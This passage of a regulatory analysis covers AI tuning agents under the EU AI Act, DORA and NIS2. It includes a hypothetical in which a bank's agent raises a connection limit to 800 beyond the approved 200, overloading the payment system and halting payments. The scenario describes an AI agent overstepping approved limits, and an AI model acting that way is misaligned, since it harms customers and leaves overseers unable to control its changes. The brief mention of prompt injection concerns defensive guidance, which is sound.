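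The largest open question is how directly a fault must endanger people for the agent to count as a safety component. Suppose an agent overloads a cloud region that hosts an ambulance service's dispatch system, and ambulances arrive late. The agent's failure has endangered people, so the new paragraph could cover it. However, Recital 55 refers to direct protection, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) excludes a forecasting system whose errors could disturb the electricity supply, because the link to any harm is not direct. This narrower reading seems more likely, since the broader one could make almost any software in a large cloud a safety component. But the draft states that the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

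### Duties and dates for a high-risk agent

The official text of the Omnibus postpones the start of the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it.

The provider has to assess the system's risks, document the system, and design it so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. They must also be aware that people tend to trust automated advice too much, which has made human approval unreliable in practice. The system has to record events automatically.

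The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it finds a serious incident, it must inform the provider and the authorities. These articles do not require a person to approve each action. An agent that adjusts a cooling system every minute could comply if a trained person had set its limits, watched it and could stop it at once.

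A company can also become a provider without selling anything, either by building an agent for a high-risk purpose or by using a general-purpose AI tool for one, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). For example, if a data-centre operator connects a general tuning agent to its cooling plant, the operator takes on the provider's duties. The original seller normally has to supply documentation, details of known failures and access for testing, but the Omnibus exempts a seller from this if it has clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one. The operator would then have to prove that the product is safe without being able to examine its internal workings.

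Under the draft guidelines, though, a seller can't rely on a general clause that excludes high-risk uses if its marketing promotes them, according to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission’s New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). A buyer should therefore keep copies of the product pages and sales presentations.

Systems on the market before December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It isn't clear which changes count as significant when a vendor updates an agent every few weeks. Replacing the language model can change an agent's behaviour a great deal, as TuxBot's results with a newer model showed, so a cautious provider would treat a new model as a significant change.

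Technical standards are also late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards meant for showing compliance had been published, and it covers the provider's quality management.

Any company that uses an AI system professionally, even an ordinary tuning agent, must already take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, though the Omnibus removed the requirement to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. The shop could sensibly start with a short course on what its agent can change and how to stop it.

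### Banks and essential services

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health, transport and cloud computing. Member states apply NIS2 through their own laws, so details vary by country. Where DORA and NIS2 overlap, banks follow DORA.

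| | DORA | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Record, test, assess, approve and verify all changes to computer systems | For cloud and data-centre providers, document changes and, depending on risk, test them first |
| Outside suppliers | Keep a register of contracts and include required terms | Manage security risks in the supply chain |
| First incident report | Within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major, and 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident |
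| Next report | Within 72 hours of the first | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
| Final report | Within a month of the previous report | Within a month of the previous report |

DORA's detailed rules also require the people who approve a change to be independent of those who request it or carry it out, and the bank to have a procedure for abandoning a change that fails. The bank still has to document and assess an emergency change afterward. These rules apply whatever tool makes the change, so they cover changes made by a tuning agent.

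DORA's requirement to test and approve changes is hard to apply to a fast agent. An agent that changes a setting every five seconds makes up to 17,280 changes a day, and no bank can have people test and approve each one. Banks already use autoscalers, which change capacity many times a day under a rule that someone approved once. A bank could argue that only setting the agent's limits counts as a change, and that each adjustment within the approved limits is normal operation. The argument is weaker for a language model than for an autoscaler's fixed rule, and a supervisor might accept it only where the limits are narrow enough for the bank to test the extreme values. DORA's text doesn't settle the point, so a bank should ask its supervisor before relying on the argument.

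Under DORA, a bank remains fully responsible when it buys a service from a supplier, and its management body answers for the risk. In November 2025, the EU's financial supervisors put the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft on a list of suppliers that they oversee directly, but this doesn't relieve banks of their own duties.

The online shop probably falls outside both laws if it sells only its own goods. If it let other traders sell through its site, it could count as an online marketplace, which NIS2 covers.

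### Official guidance on agents

Several governments have published advice that a company can use before any court has ruled. The advice isn't binding, but an auditor or judge may well ask why a company ignored it.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, is the most directly useful. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access in advance, give each agent an identity linked to a responsible person, and require human approval at defined points, such as before an irreversible action. This advice supports sorting infrastructure changes by how easily someone can undo them.

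In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, the use of hostile text to steer a model. It recommended ordinary software limits on what a system can do after an attack succeeds. A company that gives an agent broad write access and relies on its prompt for safety therefore goes against published British advice.

That month, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Australian, British and other partners published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The guidance says that language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions for such equipment. It has little bearing on database settings, but it matters for a data centre's cooling and power. An agent could recommend a higher temperature, while separate conventional controls keep the equipment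 within safe limits.

### A bank, two cloud providers and one wrong setting

Suppose a bank runs its mobile app on cloud provider B and its payment system in its own data centre. It buys a tuning agent from cloud provider A and gives the agent write access to its systems at B. This arrangement is realistic because Microsoft's agent can already have write access to Google Cloud.

The app is allowed to open up to 200 connections to the payment system, which can handle 500. To reduce latency, the agent raises the app's limit to 800. On Monday at 2 PM, the app opens more than 500 connections and payments stop for three hours, affecting 15% of the customers who use the payment system.

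Under DORA's criteria, an outage of a critical service is major if it passes at least two thresholds. It passes one if it affects more than 10% of the service's customers, and another if it lasts more than two hours. The bank's outage passes the two-hour threshold at 4 PM.

| Time | What happens or falls due |
|---|---|
| Monday, 2 PM | Payments stop and the bank notices |
| Monday, 4:30 PM | The bank classifies the incident as major |
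| Monday, 8:30 PM | First report to its financial supervisor |
| Thursday, 8:30 PM | Second report, if the bank sent the first at the deadline |
| A month after the second report | Final report, with the cause |

The bank must also tell customers without undue delay if the outage affects their financial interests. Provider B probably has nothing to report, because its service ran normally and carried out a valid request. Provider A may have nothing to report either, unless the same fault has caused serious trouble more widely. So the bank is probably the only organisation with a duty to report, and it may know the least about why the agent chose 800.

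The evidence is in three places:

| Who holds it | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Provider A | The agent's instructions, measurements and tool calls | What happened in the data centre |
| Provider B | The time, the new value and the account that made the change | Why the agent made the change |
| The bank | The approval, if any, and the payment system's failure | The agent's working, unless the bank exported it |

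If the agent borrowed an employee's identity, as Microsoft's can, B's log might record the change under the name of someone who never saw it. The bank needs A's records within days to correct that. DORA requires A's contract to include help with incidents, either free or at a price agreed in advance. If the agent supports a critical function, the bank must also have rights to inspect and audit A. The contract should go further and specify how long A keeps the agent's records and how quickly it will hand them over.

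Standard cloud contracts exclude most of the bank's losses from compensation. AWS's customer agreement limits its liability to what the customer paid for the service concerned during the previous 12 months, and it excludes lost profits. Microsoft's agreement sets a similar limit and excludes losses from interrupted business. If the bank paid A €50,000 for the agent that year and lost €2 million, it could recover at most 2.5% of its loss, and possibly nothing if all of it was lost business. Providers' uptime guarantees also usually exclude outages caused by the customer or a third party, so B would owe no credit. Microsoft offers preview features "as is", outside those guarantees, and its connections to AWS and Google Cloud launched as previews. Large banks can negotiate better terms, and this one should ask A to accept a higher liability limit for changes that its agent makes outside the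 approved range.

A and the bank would probably also dispute who was at fault. A could point out that the bank granted the permission and chose autonomous mode, much as Amazon blamed a misconfigured role after the Kiro incident. The bank could answer that a competent product would have checked the payment system's capacity first. No court appears to have decided how to divide the loss from an accident like this one.

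A new EU directive on product liability covers software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation under it for injury, damaged property or lost personal data, but companies can't claim for lost business. The Commission has withdrawn its proposal for a separate law on AI liability. For now, the bank's claim against A depends mainly on their contract and on national law. The bank's strongest evidence would be a written limit of 500 connections, agreed with A before the outage, and a log showing that the agent exceeded it.
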